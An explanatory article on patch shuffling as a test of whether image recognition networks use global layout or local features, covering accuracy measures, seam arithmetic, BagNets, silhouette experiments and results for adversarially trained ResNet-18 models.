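# Patch shuffling as a test of global and local structure in image recognition networks

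## How the test works and what it assumes

Patch shuffling is a test for computer systems that recognise objects in photographs. A researcher cuts a photograph into a grid of equal squares, rearranges the squares at random, and gives the scrambled picture to a system trained on ordinary photographs. The pixels within each square stay in place, but a dog's muzzle may end up below its paws. If the system still labels the picture "dog", it can recognise the dog without the animal's overall layout. If it fails, the layout may have mattered, but there are other possible causes, and much of the disagreement about the test concerns them.

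The test is part of a longer debate about whether image recognition networks identify objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by surface texture such as fur, bark or brickwork.

### Image classifiers and receptive fields

An image classifier takes in an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier built for it returns 1,000 scores. The network computes the scores using internal numbers called weights, which it learns from labelled photographs. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the right classes score a little higher. Researchers then freeze the weights and measure accuracy on photographs not used in training.

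Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The output is a map of numbers, called activations, which are high wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights encode. The next layer does the same to that map, so each of its units responds to a combination of these patterns and draws on a larger area of the image. With three-by-three grids, a unit in the second layer draws on five by five pixels, and one in the third layer on seven by seven. If a layer moves its grid two pixels at a time instead of one, this area grows faster in the layers above it.

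A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can influence it. In a CNN, the grid sizes and step sizes of a layer and the layers below it completely determine the receptive field, as Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*. (Vision transformers, the main rival design, can relate any part of the image to any other from the first layer on.) Deep in a typical CNN, the receptive fields cover the whole image, so the network can use overall layout, but it may not do so. Lee and colleagues note that CNNs tend to give more weight to evidence that is close together, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that serves as the reference model in much of this work, averages its last activation map over all positions before it scores the classes. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network uses relations between distant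 parts of the image.

### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

"Shape" and "texture" need narrower definitions than their everyday ones. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines an object's silhouette as its outer boundary, and "object shape" as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. It defines texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a picture filled with bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape further into global shape, the outline of the object, and local shape, the form of its parts.

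Patch shuffling separates structure by how far it extends across the image, rather than separating shape from texture. Global structure is the arrangement of parts across the whole image, including the outline. Local structure is anything that fits inside one small region, whether texture, colour or a short piece of contour. A cat's eye that falls within a single square keeps its shape after shuffling, so a network that still recognises shuffled images is not necessarily relying on texture.

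The best-known experiment on shape and texture is the cue-conflict test, which differs from patch shuffling. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface look of another, to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four CNNs then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. A substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

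Burgert and colleagues object that the cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, and a network may prefer one cue in a conflict while depending on another in ordinary photographs. They also object that the "texture" in the test images includes colour and bits of contour, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which favours any system that adds up evidence over the whole image. Human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. Patch shuffling instead damages one kind of information and measures how much accuracy falls, without setting two cues against each other.

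### The procedure, and the several meanings of "grid size"

The test divides each image in the test set into a k × k grid of square patches, rearranges the patches at random without rotating them, and records the network's answer for the shuffled image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch is 224/k pixels on a side, so k = 2 gives 4 patches of 112 by 112 pixels, k = 4 gives 16 of 56 by 56, and k = 8 gives 64 of 28 by 28. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) used these three grids and did not train its networks on the shuffled images.

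How the code picks the patch order matters at k = 2. Four patches have only 24 orderings, including the original, so about 4% of the "shuffled" images are intact unless the code excludes that ordering. At k = 4 there are about 21 trillion orderings, so an intact image is very unlikely.

The resolution of the source photograph also matters. Zhang and Zhu used Tiny ImageNet, whose images are only 64 pixels on each side before they are enlarged to 224. At k = 8, each patch contains only 8 by 8 original pixels, even after enlargement. At k = 2, their normally trained network kept 84.76% of its correct answers on Caltech-256, which has higher-resolution images, and 66.73% on Tiny ImageNet. They attribute the gap mainly to resolution, which is plausible, although the two datasets also differ in their classes and photographs.

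Published figures need converting before anyone can compare them. Burgert and colleagues write "grid size" for the number of patches per side, so their sizes 3 and 6 mean 9 and 36 patches. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, write "shuffle grid size" for the total, and their 196 is 14 patches per side, or k = 14. Lee and colleagues repeated that experiment under the same axis label, presumably with the same meaning. A quick check often settles the matter, since a total must be a square number. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists grid sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 14, which can only be patches per side. Other work gives the size of a patch in pixels: *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) goes from 32 × 32 down to 8 × 8, which on a 224-pixel image would be k = 7 and k = 28. (Its classifiers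 also trained on shuffled images, which turns the experiment into a test of what a network can learn from fragments.)

The name "patch shuffling" refers to more than one operation. Some methods with this name leave every patch in place and scramble the pixels inside, which destroys local structure and keeps the layout, the reverse of the test described here. *Beyond Classification* (2026) compares the two operations and finds opposite trends as the blocks get larger. Moving whole blocks does less harm to classification, because more of the layout survives, while scrambling pixels within blocks does more. The "local patch shuffle" in *Semantic-Constraint Matching Transformer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2023) permutes four neighbouring patches within a block and leaves the blocks where they are, so an object keeps its general form.

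### Four measures of the damage

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network gives the correct class its highest score. Top-5 accuracy, also used in this literature, is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Naseer and colleagues report top-1 accuracy on the shuffled images without adjusting for accuracy on the unshuffled ones, which gives an advantage to networks that were more accurate to begin with.

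Relative accuracy is a network's accuracy on shuffled images divided by its accuracy on the same images intact. This corrects for differences in how accurate networks are on intact images. Conditional accuracy, which Zhang and Zhu call "accuracy on correctly classified images", is calculated only on images that the network classified correctly when intact. It is the share of those images that the network still classifies correctly after shuffling.

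The last measure allows for lucky guesses. With C equally common classes, guessing alone gives an accuracy of 1/C, so Burgert and colleagues rescale:

(accuracy shuffled − 1/C) / (accuracy intact − 1/C)

On the rescaled measure, guessing scores 0 and the network's own accuracy on intact images scores 1. The correction hardly matters with 1,000 classes but matters a lot with two, where a network that falls from 90% to 54% has a relative accuracy of 0.60 but a rescaled score of only 0.10. Burgert and colleagues call both versions "relative accuracy", using the plain ratio to compare networks with people and the rescaled one to compare datasets.

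An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Two networks sort the same 1,000 images into ten classes.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on intact images | 800 | 500 |
| Correct on shuffled images | 400 | 275 |
| Correct on both versions | 392 | 220 |
| Top-1 accuracy, shuffled | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Relative accuracy | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Conditional accuracy | 0.49 | 0.44 |
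| Rescaled to chance | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Network B withstands shuffling better than network A when measured by relative accuracy, but worse when measured by conditional accuracy. The ranking reverses because relative accuracy counts images that a network got wrong when they were intact and right after the shuffle, while conditional accuracy excludes them. B had 55 such images and A had 8. Guessing would produce about 50 for B, since it got 500 intact images wrong and one guess in ten is right. Once the rescaling removes the benefit of guessing, the two networks are nearly level.

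Conditional accuracy also has a weakness, because it is calculated on a different selection of images for each network, and a weak network's selection will tend to contain only the easy ones.

### Why a sum over patches is immune

Suppose a classifier scores each patch separately and adds up the results. Write f(p, c) for the evidence that patch p gives for class c. The total for class c is then

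S(c) = f(p₁, c) + f(p₂, c) + … + f(pₙ, c)

where n = k². A shuffle along the same grid changes the order of the terms and nothing else. Every class keeps its total, so the answer cannot change, and neither can the margin between the top class and the runner-up. Such a model has an accuracy curve that is flat at that grid by construction. It would call a heap of dog parts a dog with full confidence.

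If shuffling the patches never changes a classifier's output, this shows only that the positions of the patches have no effect. It does not show that the classifier adds up the evidence from each patch. For example, a classifier could raise its score only when a wheel and a headlight both appear somewhere in the picture. Shuffling would not change its output, even though it combines evidence across patches in a way that a plain sum does not.

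Real CNNs are not fully immune to patch shuffling because their receptive fields slide across the image in small steps and overlap, so many of them straddle the lines where the researcher cuts. To see what a shuffle does to such a network, it helps to measure how much of the original layout survives and how much local detail the cuts destroy.

### Counting the joins and the seams

Call two patches joined if they sit side by side or one above the other in the intact image. A grid of size k has k(k − 1) horizontal joins and as many vertical ones, 2k(k − 1) in all. Now take one horizontal join, with patch L on the left and patch R on the right. After a random shuffle the two patches are equally likely to occupy any ordered pair of different positions, and there are k²(k² − 1) such pairs. In k(k − 1) of them R lies immediately to the right of L. The chance that the join survives is therefore

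k(k − 1) / [k²(k² − 1)] = 1 / [k(k + 1)]

and the same holds for a vertical join. Multiplying by the number of joins gives the number expected to survive:

2k(k − 1) × 1 / [k(k + 1)] = 2(k − 1) / (k + 1)

Shuffling the patches of a k × k grid breaks almost all the joins between neighbouring patches. On average, fewer than two joins survive, however fine the grid. At k = 4, the average is 1.2 out of 24. An average of exactly one patch also stays in its original position, whatever the value of k.

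The cuts are the other half of the account. Picture a purely local detector, one that responds to whatever lies in a window of r by r pixels and has no information about anything outside it. Along one side of the image, which is ks pixels long, the window can take ks − r + 1 positions. Within a single patch it has s − r + 1 positions that do not cross a cut, provided that r is no larger than s, and there are k patches in a row. Squaring to cover both directions gives the share of windows that no cut touches:

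[k(s − r + 1) / (ks − r + 1)]²

The table gives the results for a 224-pixel image. The three window sizes are the receptive fields of the BagNets, which Geirhos and colleagues also tested. These networks are designed to detect only features that fit in a small patch of the image.

| k | Patch side (pixels) | Joins when intact | Joins expected after shuffling | Uncut windows, r = 9 | Uncut windows, r = 17 | Uncut windows, r = 33 |
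|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 4 | 0.67 | 93% | 85% | 69% |
| 4 | 56 | 24 | 1.20 | 79% | 59% | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 112 | 1.56 | 55% | 21% | 0% |

A detector with a 33-pixel window uses no global structure, but three quarters of its windows contain a cut at k = 4, and all do at k = 8, because the window is wider than the patch. Its accuracy may well collapse at fine grids, and a careless reader would conclude that it had relied on the object's outline. Larger features are cut at coarser grids. For a region of 56 pixels, about the size of a face in many photographs, 46% of windows are uncut at k = 2 and less than 0.1% at k = 4.

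The count somewhat overstates the harm. The formula treats a 33-pixel window as lost even if a cut removes only three columns from its edge and leaves most of the pattern intact.

Where two unrelated patches meet, there is also usually an abrupt straight edge that was not in the photograph. Burgert and colleagues measured how shuffling changes the images themselves, using 800 ImageNet photographs at k = 6, and report that texture keeps a score of 1.000 while shape drops to 0.176. The texture score compares fine detail before and after shuffling and caps the ratio at 1, so it can detect lost detail but not detail added by the new edges. The shape score compares edges position by position, so an ear that moves across the picture in one piece lowers it just as a shredded ear would. The scores confirm that fine detail survives and that edges move, but they do not isolate the loss of global structure.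 To test the effect of the false edges alone, Burgert and colleagues also ran a control that draws the grid lines on an unshuffled image.

### Reading a steep or a flat curve

Researchers usually plot accuracy against k and look at the slope. A grid keeps most spatial relations that fit within s pixels and breaks up longer ones, so each part of the curve reflects a different range of distances. The drop from the intact image to k = 2 mostly reflects structure that spans half the image or more. The drop from k = 4 to k = 8 mostly reflects structure between 28 and 56 pixels across, which may be an eye, a hub-cap or a patch of fur. At k = 4, shuffling has already broken 95% of the joins between neighbouring patches on average, so a curve that holds up until then and collapses afterwards is poor evidence that the network relies on an object's outline. Cuts through the local features it detects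 would explain the collapse at least as well.

An early drop in accuracy, at k = 2 or 3, is better evidence that a network relies on global structure, but there are other possible explanations. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not seen images full of straight false edges, and it may fail because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same concern about silhouettes and line drawings, on which CNNs also did badly. Shuffling may also make the classes harder for any observer to tell apart. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that the accuracy lost under blurring and grid distortion depends both on what the model relies on and on how much harder the manipulation makes the categories to distinguish. When the patches are very small, the test no longer separates one network from another. Zhang and Zhu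 found similar conditional accuracy at k = 8 in all the networks they compared, and they attribute this to the severe loss of information.

A flat curve is easier to interpret. It means that the network can classify these images, among these classes, without the original layout. The network may still use the layout when the image is intact. For example, it may use both a dog's outline and its fur, and rely on the fur when the outline is gone. The result also depends on the choice of classes, because telling a dog from a truck requires much less information than telling two breeds of terrier apart. It depends too on the training regime, which includes the data, objective, image alterations and schedule used to train the network. Some modern regimes blank out squares of the training images, a technique called Cutout. Burgert and colleagues warn that networks trained in this way may owe part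 of their robustness to the resemblance between Cutout and the test.

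## Jumbled photographs, scrambled silhouettes and networks that see only patches

Psychologists have tested people on jumbled photographs since at least 1972, when Irving Biederman measured how well they recognised objects in them after a brief glance. In 2011, Parikh's *Recognizing Jumbled Images* compared people with the classifiers of the time on such photographs, to find out why the classifiers did much worse on ordinary ones. The classifiers might have been poor at reading small regions or at reading the layout. Jumbling removes the layout, so if they matched people on jumbled photographs, their weakness had to be in reading the layout.

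### People and early classifiers on jumbled photographs

Parikh drew 50 photographs per category from three collections. One had eight kinds of outdoor scene, such as coast, forest and highway. Another had eight kinds of indoor scene, such as kitchen, gym and staircase. The last had six kinds of object: aeroplane, car from behind, face, ketch, motorbike and watch. Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each image by choosing a category from a list, with no time limit.

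Parikh chose the grid size, k, based on human performance. On outdoor scenes, people's accuracy dropped significantly beyond k = 12, so Parikh used k = 12, which makes each square about 21 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide image. The same procedure gave k = 12 for objects and k = 6 for indoor scenes. Choosing the point where people go from doing well to doing badly makes easy and hard tasks roughly comparable.

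To save money, Parikh then kept only 36 of the 144 squares in each outdoor and object photograph, picked at random, and arranged them in a six-by-six grid. In a trial on outdoor scenes, people's accuracy was, if anything, higher, perhaps because each square appeared larger on the screen. A photograph with three quarters missing is hard to reassemble, so she takes this as a sign that people do not recognise jumbled photographs by mentally putting them back together.

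She plots the accuracies without stating the figures, but reports the statistical comparisons. In all three collections, people did significantly better than chance on jumbled photographs but significantly worse than on intact ones.

Parikh's simplest hypothesis for how people recognize jumbled photographs was a vote, in which each square counts as weak evidence for one category or another and the category with the most support wins. To test this, she kept 160 photographs that all ten people had named correctly when intact and whose jumbled versions drew a consistent answer, right or wrong. She then had ten people classify every square on its own, which took about 58,000 judgments. People were often wrong about single squares. But when Parikh added up the votes from all 36 squares of a photograph, the winner matched people's answer to the whole jumbled photograph about as often as people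 matched one another. The vote also predicted the mistakes people made on the jumbled photographs.

Parikh's machine version described each square with 120 numbers for colour and texture, without using a neural network, and matched it to the nearest of 500 typical squares from training photographs. Each match counted as votes for the categories, weighted by how often that typical square had occurred in each. The method summed the votes from all the squares, ignoring their order. On the full set of jumbled photographs, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's for outdoor scenes or objects. It did for indoor scenes, and she points to their more varied local appearance.

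Parikh concluded that machines already used local information about as well as people did, and that the gap on intact photographs came from global information. The reasoning is sound for her own classifier, which takes a vote over the squares and so cannot benefit, as people do, from having them in the right order. It is less secure for machine vision in general, because with only six or eight very different categories, a square of sand or foliage narrows the choice considerably. Parikh expected people to need much larger squares to tell makes of car apart. She also notes that her earlier study found people far better than machines at recognising body parts from small patches, which does not fit easily with the conclusion.

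People use layout when it is available but can still recognise many photographs without it. The same could be true of a network whose accuracy stays flat as patches are shuffled.

### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

By 2018 the leading classifiers were deep CNNs, and researchers disagreed about whether these networks had learned shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reported that networks trained on natural photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two networks, AlexNet from 2012 and the 19-layer VGG-19 from 2014, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

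When Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 40 black silhouettes, the right label was among its five highest-scoring classes for 20 of them, so it must have extracted something from the contours. But its errors were odd. For a bear whose outline was mostly straight lines, its top five included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Baker and colleagues suspected that the network responded to short stretches of contour, such as straight edges or a particular curve, without registering how these fitted together, and they tested this in their fifth experiment.

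The experiment used six silhouettes, two from the earlier set and four new ones: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19 had ranked the correct label in its top five for every intact silhouette. The researchers cut each silhouette into parts and rearranged them so that the overall outline no longer matched the object but most of the local edges survived. This method is related to patch shuffling but is not an instance of it, because it did not use a regular grid with random placement. In the converse condition, the researchers kept the overall outline of the same six silhouettes but gave them a sawtooth edge.

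Ten students saw the rearranged silhouettes among 24 intact ones and wrote down what each showed. A different ten did the same for the sawtooth versions.

| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, unlimited time | VGG-19, right label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96.67% | 94.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 36.67% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edge | 91.67% | 96.67% | 0 of 6 |

The human scores for intact silhouettes come from the 24 other objects. The 28% figure comes from the abstract and matches the average of the individual objects' scores, 28.3%, but the paper's main text gives 23.33%.

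VGG-19 missed only one of the rearranged silhouettes, the shirt, for which it suggested "sweatshirt". The abstract says the network gave the same labels as before, which is true only in this top-five sense. The probability of the right label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones, so rearrangement did impair recognition. The sawtooth edge impaired it far more. The right label fell to an average rank of about 96, and the network often proposed curly-coated dogs such as poodles.

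People and the network scored very differently, but their scores are not directly comparable because people had one attempt to name the object and the network had five. People also noticed that something was wrong. One person described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and 80% named the violin correctly when given unlimited time. Some people may have been counted as failing because they were reluctant to call a heap of parts by the name of the whole object.

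The choice of stimuli limits the result further. Baker and colleagues could test for a loss of recognition only with silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised to begin with, which were half of the original 40. On their own hypothesis, these would tend to be the ones with a distinctive local feature, such as the claw of a hammer. Six silhouettes chosen in this way cannot show that the network never uses an overall outline. In the sawtooth condition, the teeth add misleading local evidence as well as removing the original edges. The poodle labels suggest that the network processed the teeth as curly fur.

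The experiment supports the conclusion that fragments of contour were enough for VGG-19 to recognize these objects. The silhouettes were plain black, so surface texture cannot explain the result, and the finding extends the local account from textures such as fur and bark to pieces of outline. Baker and colleagues go further and conclude that such networks have no access to global shape. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own introduction, where they caution about a "latency problem" in which a network may have captured information about shape that stronger cues overshadow.

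### BagNets

If local fragments are enough to recognize six silhouettes, they might also be enough to classify the images in ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by building networks that use only local fragments. They named these networks BagNets, after the "bag of features" classifiers that dominated the field before deep learning. Those classifiers counted the local features in an image and ignored their positions, much as Parikh's had.

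A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three convolutions replaced by one-by-one convolutions. A one-by-one convolution combines the activations at a single position and takes in nothing from the neighbours, so the receptive field stops growing. Brendel and Bethge built versions in which the receptive field never exceeds 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The network then works in three steps:

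1. It computes 2,048 features from each small window of the image.
2. A linear classifier turns these features into a score for each of the 1,000 classes, which gives one map of evidence per class.
3. The network averages each map over all positions, and the class with the highest average wins.

Brendel and Bethge explain in the notes to their code that limiting the receptive field has the same effect as splitting the image into patches, so the image does not have to be cut up beforehand. The windows overlap, but no window can influence how the network processes another. Because the last step averages the evidence from all the windows, a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

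Networks limited to 17-pixel windows reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the level of AlexNet, and those with 33-pixel windows reached 87.6%. The best hand-designed bag-of-features systems had reached about 75%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the stricter top-1 measure: 41.38% for 9-pixel windows, 55.08% for 17 and 61.28% for 33. A 9-pixel window covers less than 0.2% of a 224-pixel image, and guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy.

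The windows that carried the most evidence make these numbers easier to believe. Few of the cues in them are texture in the strict sense. The BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys. They often identified tench by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. They mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of sliced cucumber.

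### Rearranging an image without cutting it

BagNets show how well a network can recognize images using only small windows. To test whether ordinary networks work similarly, Brendel and Bethge needed to rearrange images for a network with large receptive fields, and they chose not to simply shuffle squares.

They object that cutting an image into squares and shuffling them changes both the order of local features and how often each one occurs, because many receptive fields straddle the cuts, as in the earlier seam calculation. A network that ignores order still depends on those counts, so a fair test of it should change the order while leaving the counts alone. If accuracy falls after shuffling, the cause may be the lost order or the altered counts.

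They turned instead to texture synthesis, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2015. It generates a new image that matches certain summary statistics of the original. Write Fᵢ(x) for the activation of feature i at position x in some layer of the network. For each pair of features, the method computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x) Fⱼ(x)

where the sum runs over all positions. The total records how strongly features i and j occur together, but not where. Starting from random noise, the method adjusts the pixels until these totals match those of the original photograph. The result looks like the photograph's contents stirred together, without straight cuts.

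VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-19, scored 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the texturised ones, a relative accuracy of 0.88. These scores are presumably top-5 accuracy, the main measure in the paper. Brendel and Bethge conclude that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features rather than on integrating global shape. They add that people find the texturised images much harder, but they illustrate this with examples and give no human scores.

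The result is informative because VGG-16 could have used the layout. Its final layers weight each position in the last activation map separately, so rearranging an image's contents might easily have caused it to misclassify the image. But the test also favours the network, because the synthesis matches activations from a VGG network and so preserves the features that this family of networks computes. Units in the upper layers have large receptive fields, so matching their activations can preserve sizeable fragments of an object along with its texture.

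The test also did not carry over to ResNets or to DenseNets, another family of deep CNNs. Texture synthesis was known to work badly with both, for reasons nobody fully understood, so the paper has no comparable figure for ResNet-50, the network on which the BagNets are based.

### Information that suffices and information that a network uses

BagNets show that small windows contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may not classify them in the same way. When either of two kinds of information is enough for a task, high accuracy cannot show which one a network relies on.

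A toy example in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* shows the difference. A network learned to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Either shape or position was enough to solve the task, so showing that shape was sufficient would not have revealed which one the network used. The researchers found that it had learned position when they moved the objects to new corners.

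Brendel and Bethge were aware of the gap and ran further tests on ordinary networks. In one, they tested whether distant parts of an image contribute independently to the score for a class. If hiding a dog's muzzle lowers the score for "dog" by 2 and hiding its tail lowers it by 1, then hiding both should lower it by 3 if the contributions add up. In a BagNet this holds exactly, provided the hidden regions are further apart than the window size. They hid a regular pattern of squares covering about a quarter of each image, first one square at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, the effects were almost additive for squares more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

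This is better evidence of what ordinary networks use than the accuracy of the BagNets, because it comes from the ordinary networks themselves. But it doesn't rule out that the positions of the parts matter. A network could add up the evidence from each patch, with no interaction between patches, and still give a patch of sky more weight at the top of the image than at the bottom.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether BagNets and ordinary networks depend on the same places in an image. They hid the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, about an eighth of the image. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. When they instead chose the squares using four methods with access to ResNet-50's internals, the most effective method lowered the probability only to 0.38. The networks evidently draw on many of the same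 regions, although ResNet-50 may also use the relations between those regions.

They wrote, fairly carefully, that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy "at least in part". Brendel was similarly measured in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. He accepted that deep learning had brought a leap and suggested only that it was shorter than some people had hoped. In the same article, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said that these architectures can integrate local features into global patterns, but that standard training does not automatically make them do so.

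These findings describe networks from 2012 to about 2017. Doshi and colleagues later tested networks on images that cannot be identified from their patches alone. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 squares, arranged one way to show a wolf, for example, and another way to show an elephant. A network scores only if it names both pictures correctly from nine categories, which guessing would achieve about 1% of the time. The BagNets scored between 1.38% and 5.5%. Their windows can straddle the joins between squares, so these low scores indicate that the joins do not reveal the answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, which is low but well above guessing, and suggests that it can make some use of arrangement.

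Success on these pairs shows that a network can use arrangement when no other cue is available, but not that it does so on everyday photographs. Scores varied widely among the 86 networks, and the best came close to human scores. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.35% and 74.96%. The first, trained on class labels, named both pictures in 23.61% of the pairs, and the second, trained on images with captions, did so in 77.78%.

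## Adversarially trained networks

Differences in training probably explain why the two vision transformers scored so differently on rearranged images. Adversarial training is another change in how networks are trained. It is meant to protect them against adversarial examples, not to make them use shape. These examples are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarially trained networks lose much more accuracy under patch shuffling than ordinary networks do. The researchers who found this took it as evidence that the networks recognise objects by shape, but lower accuracy to begin with or a preference for coarse detail could also explain it.

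### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a network's average error on labelled images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even on the worst slightly altered version of each image:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label and f is the network. The loss ℓ grows as the network gives the right class less support. The perturbation δ is a change to the pixels, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

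Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move the pixel values a small step in the harmful direction.
3. If the total change has left the permitted set, pull it back to the nearest permitted one.
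4. Repeat, typically between 7 and 20 times, then train the network on the result with the original label.

A cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes a single large step.

Researchers limit the size of δ in two main ways. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few values may change a lot if the rest hardly change. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values. With values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 12 allows each to change by 12/√150,528 ≈ 0.031, or about 8/255, if all change equally.

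The small image changes used in adversarial training can add or erase a faint fine pattern, but they cannot move part of an object, such as an animal's ear. Training a network to withstand them may therefore make it rely less on fine patterns. It might rely instead on the overall layout, or just on coarser local features.

### Eleven versions of ResNet-18

Zhang and Zhu trained eleven copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on each of two datasets. Caltech-256 has 30,607 photographs in 257 categories, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Every copy started from weights trained on ImageNet. They trained nine copies adversarially, four with ℓ∞ limits, three with ℓ2 limits and two with the one-step method. They trained another normally. The last was an "underfitting" control, which trained on unaltered images but reached only about the same accuracy as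 the adversarially trained networks.

The table gives each network's accuracy on intact images, followed by its conditional accuracy, which is the share of the images it classified correctly when intact that it still classifies correctly after shuffling. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Caltech intact | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Tiny ImageNet intact | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
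| Normal | 83.32 | 84.76 | 51.50 | 10.84 | 72.02 | 66.73 | 24.87 | 4.48 |
| Underfitted | 69.04 | 75.59 | 33.41 | 6.03 | 60.05 | 59.22 | 23.62 | 4.38 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 79.11 | 78.11 | 35.03 | 8.42 | 69.42 | 60.19 | 23.24 | 6.08 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 76.51 | 74.25 | 30.77 | 9.00 | 67.06 | 55.96 | 19.95 | 5.61 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.22 | 68.54 | 26.45 | 8.18 | 61.85 | 49.54 | 18.23 | 6.30 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.41 | 58.13 | 20.14 | 7.70 | 54.42 | 41.08 | 16.05 | 6.83 |
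| ℓ2, 4 | 74.12 | 69.65 | 28.21 | 7.72 | 64.24 | 51.94 | 17.79 | 5.89 |
| ℓ2, 8 | 69.75 | 63.36 | 22.19 | 8.48 | 58.21 | 47.67 | 16.28 | 6.50 |
| ℓ2, 12 | 65.54 | 58.25 | 21.03 | 7.85 | 53.44 | 42.23 | 16.95 | 7.66 |
| One step, 4 | 73.91 | 70.50 | 28.41 | 6.03 | 63.43 | 50.68 | 16.84 | 5.98 |
| One step, 8 | 70.88 | 64.48 | 22.94 | 8.07 | 66.21 | 57.42 | 20.70 | 4.73 |

The paper's label "Patch-shuffle 1" is confusing because it must mean the first level of shuffling, 2 × 2, rather than k = 1. The main text gives the normal network's scores under this label as 84.76% and 66.73%, and the appendix lists the same two numbers under 2 × 2. With k = 1, the images would be intact and conditional accuracy would be 100% by definition. "Patch-shuffle 8", in the same passage, does mean k = 8.

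At k = 2 and k = 4, the normal network beats all nine adversarially trained ones on both datasets. The gap widens as the adversarial training gets stronger. When the ℓ∞ limit rises from 1/255 to 8/255, the Caltech score at k = 2 falls from 78.11% to 58.13%. An ℓ2 limit of 12 permits changes of about the same size as an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the network trained with it scores almost the same, 58.25%. Because the networks were trained separately, such a regular pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

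At k = 8 the differences nearly disappear. The cuts have broken up the larger local features as well as the layout, so every network scores too low for a gap as large as the 27 points at k = 2. The scores are still well above chance, which is about 0.4% on Caltech and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet the order reverses, and the network with an ℓ2 limit of 12 scores highest. This cannot be only because the images it classified correctly before shuffling were easier, since those it classified correctly both before and after shuffling make up 4.1% of the entire test set, compared with 3.2% for the normal network. But the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

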